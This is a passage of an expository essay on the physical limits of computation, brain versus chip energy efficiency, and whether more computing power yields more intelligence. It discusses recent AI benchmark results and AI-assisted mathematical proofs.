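Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of it went into computing, the limit would be

2 × (9 × 10¹⁶) / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Dividing the machine into many parallel parts would not raise this number, because a thousand parts sharing the same energy would each run a thousand times more slowly.

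The limit on memory comes from entropy. Ten switches with two positions each have 2¹⁰ possible arrangements and can store 10 bits, and a system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Physicists define entropy as S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the same system can store S/(k ln 2) bits. A kilogram of matter in a litre therefore stores the most when its entropy is greatest. Lloyd estimated that maximum entropy by supposing that the whole kilogram had turned into radiation, which would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin. This gives a limit of about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

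Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten centimetres of this computer, and no signal can travel faster. In that time each bit could flip about ten billion times, so the parts would have to do most of their work without exchanging signals, and some problems can't be divided up that way. Compressing the computer would shorten this delay. If it were compressed far enough, it would become a black hole, and a signal would travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. It would perform the same number of operations per second but store only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Knowing whether anyone could get an answer out of it would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has.

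Lloyd warned that "there is no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious designers become. The memory of his computer would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and someone would have to control it precisely. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

Lloyd also considered a computer made from a kilogram of matter in its ordinary form, which has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons changed each bit 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This is more plausible than a contained explosion, but heat would be a serious obstacle. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred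 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A computer of conventional design would therefore reach the limit on heat long before the limit on speed.

### The cost of erasing a bit

To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, but the laws of physics don't let different states of the world merge, so the difference has to go somewhere else. Usually it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the least heat is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

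1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At the Landauer limit, that would pay for

20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

This is seven million times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It would be a mistake to conclude that brains are seven million times less efficient than physics allows, because erasures and FLOP are different units:

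- An erasure is the loss of one bit of information about what the machine was doing before.
- A logical operation is one step on one or a few bits. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because the output reveals the input. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possibilities for the inputs, and some information is gone.
- A FLOP is a complete piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and a chip needs hundreds or thousands of logical operations to carry it out.

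The number of erasures in a FLOP depends on the circuit. If each FLOP erased one bit, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this limit to about 10²¹ for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ for the multiplier circuits in use now, which discard many intermediate results. The last figure is 10,000 times his central estimate for the brain, but only 100 times the top of his main range.

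This fourth method of his would give a firm upper bound on the brain's computing if brains did standard FLOP, but we don't know that they do. He still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed these figures, partly because several experts were confident that it doesn't and partly because the other methods mostly give lower numbers.

### Computing without erasing

According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors erase many bits in every clock cycle, up to one per logic gate. But a computer can work without erasing bits. A Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores all three original bits, so no information is lost and there is no minimum amount of heat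 the gate must release.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that every computation can be done using only reversible steps. A machine can save all its intermediate results as it calculates, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the calculation backwards. This returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its starting state without erasing anything. The Landauer limit therefore restricts erasing information, not computing itself.

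Reversible computing needs more memory and more steps than ordinary computing, and a machine must run extremely slowly to avoid nearly all heat. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) prove in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that a machine supplied with blank memory can record any amount of information while giving off as little heat as one likes, but blanking that memory beforehand takes energy. A machine that reuses its memory must give off at least the heat set by Landauer's limit when it clears it, and a real machine also has to clear away its errors. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that save energy, but nobody has built a competitive processor that way.

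### Neurons and chips

Neurons are much slower than transistors:

| | Neurons | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest steps | about 1,000 per second | 1 to 2 billion per second |
| Fastest signals | about 100 metres per second | about half the speed of light |
| Distance a signal travels in one step | about 10 centimetres | about 8 to 15 centimetres |

Signal speed and clock speed are both about a million times higher in computers than in brains, so a signal crosses a brain or a small computer in roughly one step of that system's clock. Cannell (2022) points out this coincidence in *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on the forum LessWrong.

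Neurons are much slower than the physical limit on speed requires. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, a part with only 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy could switch up to 18 trillion times a second. Cannell attributes the slowness of neurons to the energy that speed would take. Running the same circuit faster takes proportionally more power, which an animal has to get from food. On his account, the brain evolved to use its small energy supply on a huge but slow memory, which suits an animal that has to remember decades of experience.

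Signal delay also affects how large a machine can be. A chip-like signal travels about 150 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a machine that worked at the pace of neurons could be as wide as a small country and still send a signal across itself in one step. At the pace of chips, the machine would have to fit on a desk. Even light in empty space travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). Larger machines can run at that speed, but signals between their distant parts take more than one step.

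Shrinking a brain would make it harder to cool. Cannell estimates that the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than the physical minimum for a computer of equal power. But a brain a tenth as wide that used the same power would have a hundredth of the surface through which to lose heat. Without active cooling, it would reach almost 1,200 kelvin and glow red.

When people say that one chip matches a brain, they usually mean only that it can do as much arithmetic. Brains have an advantage that FLOP/s do not measure, because a synapse stores information and computes with it in the same place, while most chips keep their data in separate memory. Cannell calculates that an ordinary graphics chip simulating a brain-sized network would have to fetch about 10¹⁵ bits from that memory at every step. At 100 steps a second, moving the data alone would take about 300 kilowatts. A 2021 chip also had less than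 a thousandth of the memory required.

### Whether the brain is already near its best

Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit on energy efficiency. If so, hardware has little room to improve once machines match brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had estimated the gap at a factor of about a million.

Cannell argues that the brain, which runs on 10 or 20 watts, is not far above the minimum power it needs, for three main reasons. First, a reliable bit needs about 50 times the Landauer energy, because at the Landauer energy random heat would constantly flip it. Second, a synapse multiplies signals by letting charged particles through, and it needs about 100,000 of them to be as precise as 8-bit arithmetic. For all the synapses together, this takes between 0.1 and 1 watt. Third, the brain's wiring must lose some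 energy for every nanometre that a signal travels, which he estimates at about 1 watt in total.

In a reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil answers each part:

- A reliable bit has to contain more energy than the Landauer limit, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit.
- Nothing obliges a machine to multiply the way synapses do. The minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is almost 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure.
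- Moving information has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing.

Cannell answered that he had used "thermodynamic limits" to mean the limits for conventional computers, which do not recover energy. He conceded that he should have said so every time he used the term.

He and two others then paid for a prize contest to test Cannell's claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results. One entrant calculated the energy used by an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long. With one watt going in, about 0.9 watts turn to heat, and in theory the cable can carry 160 billion bits per second. That works out to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit for each millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's supposed minimum for wires, which was about 10⁻¹⁴. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, rejected the model behind that minimum,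 which treats a wire as a row of tiny tiles that each copy a bit from the last. He argued that in a short wire the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so nothing gets copied. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk in favour of Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

The critics are right about the physics, but a cable as thick as a finger is no use inside a processor, so the example doesn't show that engineers can do much better with wires a few nanometres wide. An estimate by Ho and colleagues for CMOS, the technology of nearly all current processors, is more relevant. (Ege Erdil, one of the three, also won a prize in the contest.) They assumed that the minimum energy for each switch of a transistor is between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules and that a 4-bit operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches. They then added the energy for charging the wires, and drew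 values at random from all these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, give or take a factor of about five.

Dividing Carlsmith's estimates by 20 watts puts the brain on the same scale. The figures for the B200 and R200, two newer Nvidia chips, and for the supercomputer El Capitan come from Sharma.

| System | Operations per joule | Type of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, 2024 | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | 64-bit |
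| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 16-bit |
| B200, 2024, at its peak | 4 × 10¹² | 16-bit |
| R200, 2026, at its peak | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 4-bit |
| Brain, if 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough | 5 × 10¹¹ | |
| Brain, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough | 5 × 10¹³ | |
| Brain, if 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is needed | 5 × 10¹⁵ | |
| Estimated CMOS ceiling | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 16-bit |
| Estimated CMOS ceiling | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4-bit |

Less precise arithmetic takes less energy, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The peaks are the manufacturer's figures. Sharma assumes that real AI work gets about 10¹² operations per joule once cooling, idle time and data movement are included.

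On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is about 36 times as efficient as an H100, and the best possible CMOS chip would be between 6 and 94 times as efficient as the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, even the best CMOS chip would barely match it. Cannell's conclusion may therefore be roughly right for chips of the present kind, although his argument from thermodynamics fails. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the CMOS limit leaves out reversible, optical and analog designs, and chips that compute inside their memory. Brains use analog computation and compute inside their memory, so the CMOS limit doesn't apply to every computer that engineers could build.

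### Efficiency and size

Even if Cannell is right and no machine ever gets more computing out of a joule than a brain does, a machine could still use more joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts because a body has to feed it and a skull has to hold it, and neither restriction applies to a building with its own power station.

Cannell's own figures illustrate this. He calculates that a machine equivalent to a brain but a thousand times faster would need around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens. It would get through a year of thinking in less than nine hours. A one-gigawatt data centre as efficient as a brain could do the computing of 50 million brains. In the discussion that followed DaemonicSigil's reply, one participant suggested that people could just make more chips. Cannell answered, correctly, that this takes time and money, but those are not physical limits.

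His argument is stronger against the idea that a machine could become vastly more capable overnight on the hardware it already has. That hardware's efficiency is fixed, so any sudden gain would have to come from better software, and a limit on joules is not evidence about how much software can improve.

The world's AI computers together already do far more computing than one brain. According to Sharma, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. If 5 to 30 per cent of their computing was for AI, that share came to between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s. This equals the computing of about 2 to 11 million brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, or 18,000 to 110,000 brains at 10¹⁷. (Sharma gives 100,000 as the low end, but the paper's own figures imply about 18,000.) Even at 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, an estimate Carlsmith considers unlikely, the total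 would match at least one brain. These computers do not work as one machine, and most of them run separate small tasks.

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power from all sources. If computers were as efficient as brains, one per cent of this would run the equivalent of 10 billion brains, more than there are people. At the 10¹² operations per joule that Sharma assumes for current chips, it would run about 200 million, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Neither figure requires new physics.

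### Today's AI and the thermodynamic limit

Two papers from 2026 compare current AI systems with the Landauer limit. One of them, *Photons = Tokens* (2026), estimates that a mid-sized language model uses about 1.8 joules per token (a word or part of a word) and concludes that AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. At room temperature, 1.8 joules is enough energy for about 6 × 10²⁰ erasures at the Landauer limit. The paper's conclusion therefore implies a minimum of 6 to 60 erasures per token, which is about enough to record the token but not to compute what it should be.

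The gap is much smaller if we also count the computation needed to produce each token. If a model does a trillion arithmetic operations per token and each operation erases a thousand bits, it erases 10¹⁵ bits per token, and current hardware uses about 600,000 times the minimum energy needed to do that. Which comparison is right depends on whether the next token could be found with far fewer operations, a question thermodynamics doesn't settle.

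Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring how many bits a system learns about the structure of its environment for each joule it uses. At room temperature, a system that reuses its memory can't learn more than about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits for each joule it gives off as heat. As an example, they compare two language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million adjustable numbers and one with a billion. The larger model compressed a billion tokens of new text by an extra 450 million bits, and its training took an extra 4.4 billion joules. That is about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 10²¹ times below the limit.

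The size of that gap means little by itself, because a test on two billion tokens would have doubled the result. Takahashi and Hayashi say such numbers depend on conventions and are useful mainly for comparing systems under the same rules. They still conclude that today's training methods waste energy because of their algorithms and hardware, not because of thermodynamic limits.

For a very large machine on Earth, getting rid of heat may be the tighter physical limit. In their speculative essay *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, its main limit within decades will be how much heat the Earth can radiate into space. Solar power adds almost nothing to the heat the Earth must radiate, since the ground and air would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but nuclear and fossil fuels do add to it. Computers in orbit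 would keep their heat away from the Earth, but they would need radiators several square kilometres in area. Zhu and Zhu do not calculate how much heat would be too much. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so a machine that gave off a thousandth as much heat would use six times the energy people use now. At the efficiency of a brain, it would have the computing power of 6 trillion brains.

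## Whether more computation gives more intellect

A machine with the computing power of a trillion brains might think no better than one brain. For example, a data centre that only counted upwards from one would do an enormous amount of computing without producing any ideas. Step 4 of the six-step argument is therefore that more computation, *organised in the right way*, gives more intellect. The 2014 sentence on physical law does not address this step.

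Anyone who had a program that thought as well as a good scientist could get more out of it just by running it on more hardware, but other gains would require a better program.

### Running the same mind on more hardware

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. Each helps with some tasks much more than others:

| Advantage | Example of a task it helps | Example of a task it hardly helps |
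|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | reading every paper on a disease in an afternoon | answering a question on which there is no data |
| Faster thinking | finding a long proof | a trial that must follow patients for five years |
| Larger working memory | keeping a million lines of code in view | deciding which of those lines matter |
| Moving between computers | upgrading to faster hardware without retraining | getting more out of the old hardware |
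| Exact copying | checking ten thousand separate contracts | a calculation in which each step needs the previous result |
| Sharing experience | teaching every copy what one has learned | a situation that no copy has met |

A program needs training only once and can then be copied, whereas every surgeon has to be trained separately. Copies of the same program can also pool the adjustments that learning makes to their internal numbers. This sharing has a limit, because a record of what another agent did may not show what would have happened if that agent had acted differently.

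Copies also share their faults. Suppose each of 101 advisers has a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If they are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time, however many copies are added.

Even so, more hardware alone could greatly increase what an expert-level program can do. For a group of 20,000 experts, the standard set by Genewein and colleagues requires 200,000 years of work in one year. Running 20,000 copies of the program at ten times human speed would provide that much work. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the copies would need 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or between 2 and 11 per cent of Sharma's estimate of the world's AI computing in 2024. The copies would also have to cooperate as well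 as the experts do, and the problem would have to be one that thinking can solve.

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, sees an advantage in how slowly people communicate. People can communicate only a little of what they think, so they have to form compact ideas about the world and about each other. A machine that can send and store everything may never need such ideas. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human ideas anyway, but say they don't know whether that is enough.

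### Why searching harder is not enough

Chess shows how easily a program can waste computation. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that considers every move, every reply and so on must examine about 35ⁿ positions to look *n* half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn. A computer a million times faster can therefore look only about four half-moves further:

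log 1,000,000 / log 35 = 6 / 1.544 ≈ 3.9

The program can use a method called alpha-beta pruning to skip many positions without changing which move it chooses. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a different move would let the opponent take its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs only about the square root of the original number of positions, so the faster computer gains about eight half-moves instead of four. A game of 40 moves by each player has 80 half-moves, and more than 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves.

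Genewein and colleagues conclude that adding computing power to brute-force search fails on almost every problem beyond toy ones, including chess. Strong chess programs play well because they evaluate positions without playing them out to the end and concentrate their search on promising moves.

IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that the modern program Stockfish, running on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, would play as well as Deep Blue. Stockfish needs less computation because its methods are better, but its developers used a lot of computation to find some of those methods, by playing huge numbers of test games on volunteers' computers.

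The same is true of AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in Science in 2018. They gave it only the rules of chess. It then played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on about 5,000 specialised chips, and used the results to train a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

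AlphaZero needed more than a thousandth of its rival's computing, because its network did far more arithmetic on each position. Its designers used computation to give the program better judgement. Most of that computation took place once, in training, and the program used the result in every later game.

### Computing and method in language models

Language models also gain ability from more computation, but with diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well models predict text as their size, data and computing grow together. The error was proportional to the computing raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, ten times the computing reduces the error by about 11 per cent, and a million times the computing halves it. The curve doesn't show what a model with half the error could do, since a small improvement in prediction may bring a useful new skill or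 none.

A better training method can improve a model without extra computing. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same amount of computing as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many adjustable numbers but learned from more than four times as much text. It did better on nearly every test, including a large set of exam questions, where it scored about 67 per cent to Gopher's 60.

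For the field as a whole, yearly estimates by Genewein and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the gains from computing and from algorithms. Cheaper hardware and higher spending together multiply computing by about 3.75 a year, and better algorithms have the effect of multiplying it by another 3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for about 45 per cent of the growth in effective compute, or about 58 per cent if they improve sixfold each year, as one newer estimate they cite suggests. Most of the improvement in algorithms comes from many small changes rather than rare breakthroughs. The estimates for algorithms measure how much less computing researchers need to match an existing result, so they don't show how much of a new ability comes from better algorithms.

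### What no machine can compute

No computer, even a superintelligent one, can determine for every program whether it ever stops. But nobody has shown that people can do this either, since the argument from Gödel's theorem that human minds surpass computers fails. The limits of computability don't cap machine intelligence at the human level, just as the speed of light doesn't prevent a rocket from overtaking a cyclist.

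Other problems are solvable but may take too long. In 3-SAT, the task is to set a row of on-off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each mentioning three switches. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings. A program that tries them all can handle only about 20 more switches if its computer becomes a million times faster. Before 2026, the running time of the best proven methods grew roughly as 1.31ⁿ, so the same speedup would let them handle about 50 more switches.

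These figures are for the hardest cases. Chip designers routinely solve problems of this kind with very many switches, because real circuits have structure that a program can exploit. A machine can also beat people at a hard problem without solving every case exactly. For instance, it can find shorter delivery routes than any human planner even if it misses the shortest one.

Computer scientists rely on some limits they have not proved. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it by finding a method whose running time grows more slowly. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the method is still too slow to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions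 are quick to check is also quick to solve. Within hours, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a nearly identical proof.

Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker result than its paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Independent researchers had not yet verified either company's proof when NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* appeared. GeekWeek reports that the method needs so much hardware that it has little practical use for now. If the proofs are right, the supposed limit on all machines applied only to the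 methods people had found.

### Whether people are already universal

Deutsch, who proposed the strict principle about simulating physical systems, denies that any machine could understand things that are closed to people. His 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. With enough time and memory, any universal computer can run any program that another computer can run.
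2. Understanding something means creating a good explanation of it, and a being either can create new explanations or can't.
3. People can, and nothing that has an explanation is closed to them. They are "universal explainers".
4. So a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with technology.

Even if Deutsch is entirely right, a machine could be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which concerns performance, if it thought much faster than a person. A mind that thought a million times faster would do 19,000 years of thinking in a week. A person could in principle follow all of it, but would die long before reaching the end.

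He also leaves out differences in method. Suppose two equally fast computers sort a million names. One compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other sorts small groups and merges them, which takes about 20 million. Both can do the job, but the second is 25,000 times more efficient. Minds that can all create explanations might also differ in how efficiently they do it.

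Deutsch could answer that a method is knowledge, which people can learn. People can learn a method for sorting, but they can't use a method that requires keeping a billion numbers in mind unless a computer does most of the computation. People might eventually extend their brains with computers, but "more intelligent than people" refers to people as they are now.

The second premise is also doubtful. Universality in computing is precisely defined and has been proved, but nobody has a similar proof for the ability to explain. If Deutsch is right, no machine will surpass people in the way people surpass chimpanzees. This would rule out the most extreme form of quality superintelligence, but not a machine that discovers in a year what would take people a thousand years.

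### Where intelligence has to wait

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could achieve. He argued that progress needs more than intelligence. Cells take time to grow, and experiments often have to follow one another. Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have many clever theories but few accelerators to test them. Laws and human habits also slow progress.

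The effect of such delays is easy to calculate. If thinking takes up a share *t* of a project's time and a machine thinks *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − t + t/s)

If 90 per cent of the work on a project is thinking, a machine that thinks a million times faster finishes it in about a tenth of the time. If half of the work is thinking, the machine takes about half the time. Amodei guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which is also about ten times faster.

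A more intelligent researcher might also spend less time waiting for experiments, by designing ones that answer several questions at once or by replacing some with simulations. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round many of the obstacles over time. But Genewein and colleagues point out that a machine still has to wait for any experiment it can't simulate precisely enough, giving the weather, living things and economies as examples. In a system where small errors double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.

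These limits apply to what intelligence achieves, not to intelligence itself. They should matter least in subjects that need no experiments, such as mathematics.

### Recent test results

AI systems have improved very quickly on three tests that researchers designed to be hard for them:

| Test | What it asks for | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | answers to research-level mathematics problems | about 5 per cent, July 2025 | 97.6 per cent, September 2026 |
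| ARC-AGI-3 | success in unfamiliar interactive environments | 0.5 per cent, March 2026 | 62.7 per cent, September 2026 |
| METR's time horizon | tasks, mostly in software, measured by how long they take skilled people | 60 minutes, for a model released in February 2025 | at least 16 hours, for a model tested in March 2026 |

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the research institute Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 between the two results. Still, errors in the first set can hardly explain so large a rise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the later score and afterwards solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved.

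In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave two scores for the same model on the same day, which is a rare comparison. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, the program that passes information between the model and the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. People solve all the test's environments. The extra 37 points came from the change of harness, although the second harness may also have used a different amount of computing.

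METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months, or 8-fold growth a year. The tenfold yearly growth in effective compute falls between the two, so horizons have grown roughly in proportion to it. That fits step 4, but similar growth rates don't prove that more compute caused the longer horizons. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

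Companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders can't tell how much of these gains came from more computing and how much from better methods.

### The run of mathematical proofs

Models have also solved problems that nobody had solved before. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes two announcements by OpenAI. In May 2026 the company said that a language model had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In September it announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That problem is one of the seven Millennium problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

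On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in which Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that one of them proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous problem in mathematics. Many came with Lean proofs, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the company warned the rest may contain errors. The number of manuscripts is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

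The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. Bernhard Riemann connected the function with the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

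The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their certificate rests on four checks:

- Experts in number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
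- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A mistake would therefore have to get past every checker. But James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told reporters that no human yet fully understands the proof (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In a statement on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but neither declared the problem solved nor awarded the prize (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). It was waiting for mathematicians to reach a "rigorous human understanding".

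A machine has helped to establish a truth for reasons that nobody can yet fully follow. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line of the code, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read it once. Deutsch can say that people are able to understand it given enough time, and Alpöge expects that they will soon simplify it.

The proof doesn't show that Claude could have done this alone. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a note in which Alpöge says he chose the approach, combined two ideas in a simpler problem, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

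People may also have been close to a proof without machines. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI. Mathematicians are still examining it, and he says it is far from ready. If the draft can be completed, AI will have reached the result sooner than people, but people could have reached it too.

As evidence for step 4, the proof shows that a machine can contribute ideas at the highest level of a difficult subject. It doesn't show how much of that ability came from more computing. Working that out would require Anthropic to publish how much computing Claude used and how earlier models did on the same problem with the same amount.

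### Where nothing checks the answer

AI agents did much worse at research with no automatic test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

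The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the human researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents proposed directions much like those the researchers had taken, but ruled them out using small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the work, often for the same faults that the researchers later found, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

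More computing would not have saved these papers, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They lacked the judgement to see that the work wasn't good enough, and they couldn't think of a better plan when reviewers told them so.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

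A plausible explanation for the contrast with mathematics is that software can check proofs reliably. Suppose that a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem at each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts, and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. Lean can then pick out the valid proof. An agent that writes 5,000 research papers may also produce a good one, but it can't identify that paper without a reliable way to judge them.

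If each attempt has a one in 10³⁰ chance of finding a proof, no computer that people could build soon will find it by repetition, even with a perfect checker. Faster hardware alone will not search chess to the end either. The model first needs ideas that make success more likely. AlphaZero learned such ideas from games it could score, and language models may learn them from proofs that Lean can check. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that abilities gained this way don't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

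Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models. If those agents produce research that the original authors would accept, that will be evidence that the gains extend to work without a checker, though it won't by itself show whether computing or method caused them.

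## Whether people can find and build such a machine

Step 5 of the six-step argument is that people can find a suitable arrangement of matter for a superintelligent machine and build it. This doesn't follow from physics permitting such a machine. Physics also permits a mile-wide gold sphere, but nobody is ever likely to make one. Several writers claim to have shown that people can't find and build a superintelligent machine. The main evidence that people can is that evolution produced human brains without any foresight.

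### Evolution as a search

Natural selection keeps variations that help organisms reproduce, whether or not they increase intelligence. Engineers can work toward intelligence deliberately, so it seems they should produce it faster than evolution did.

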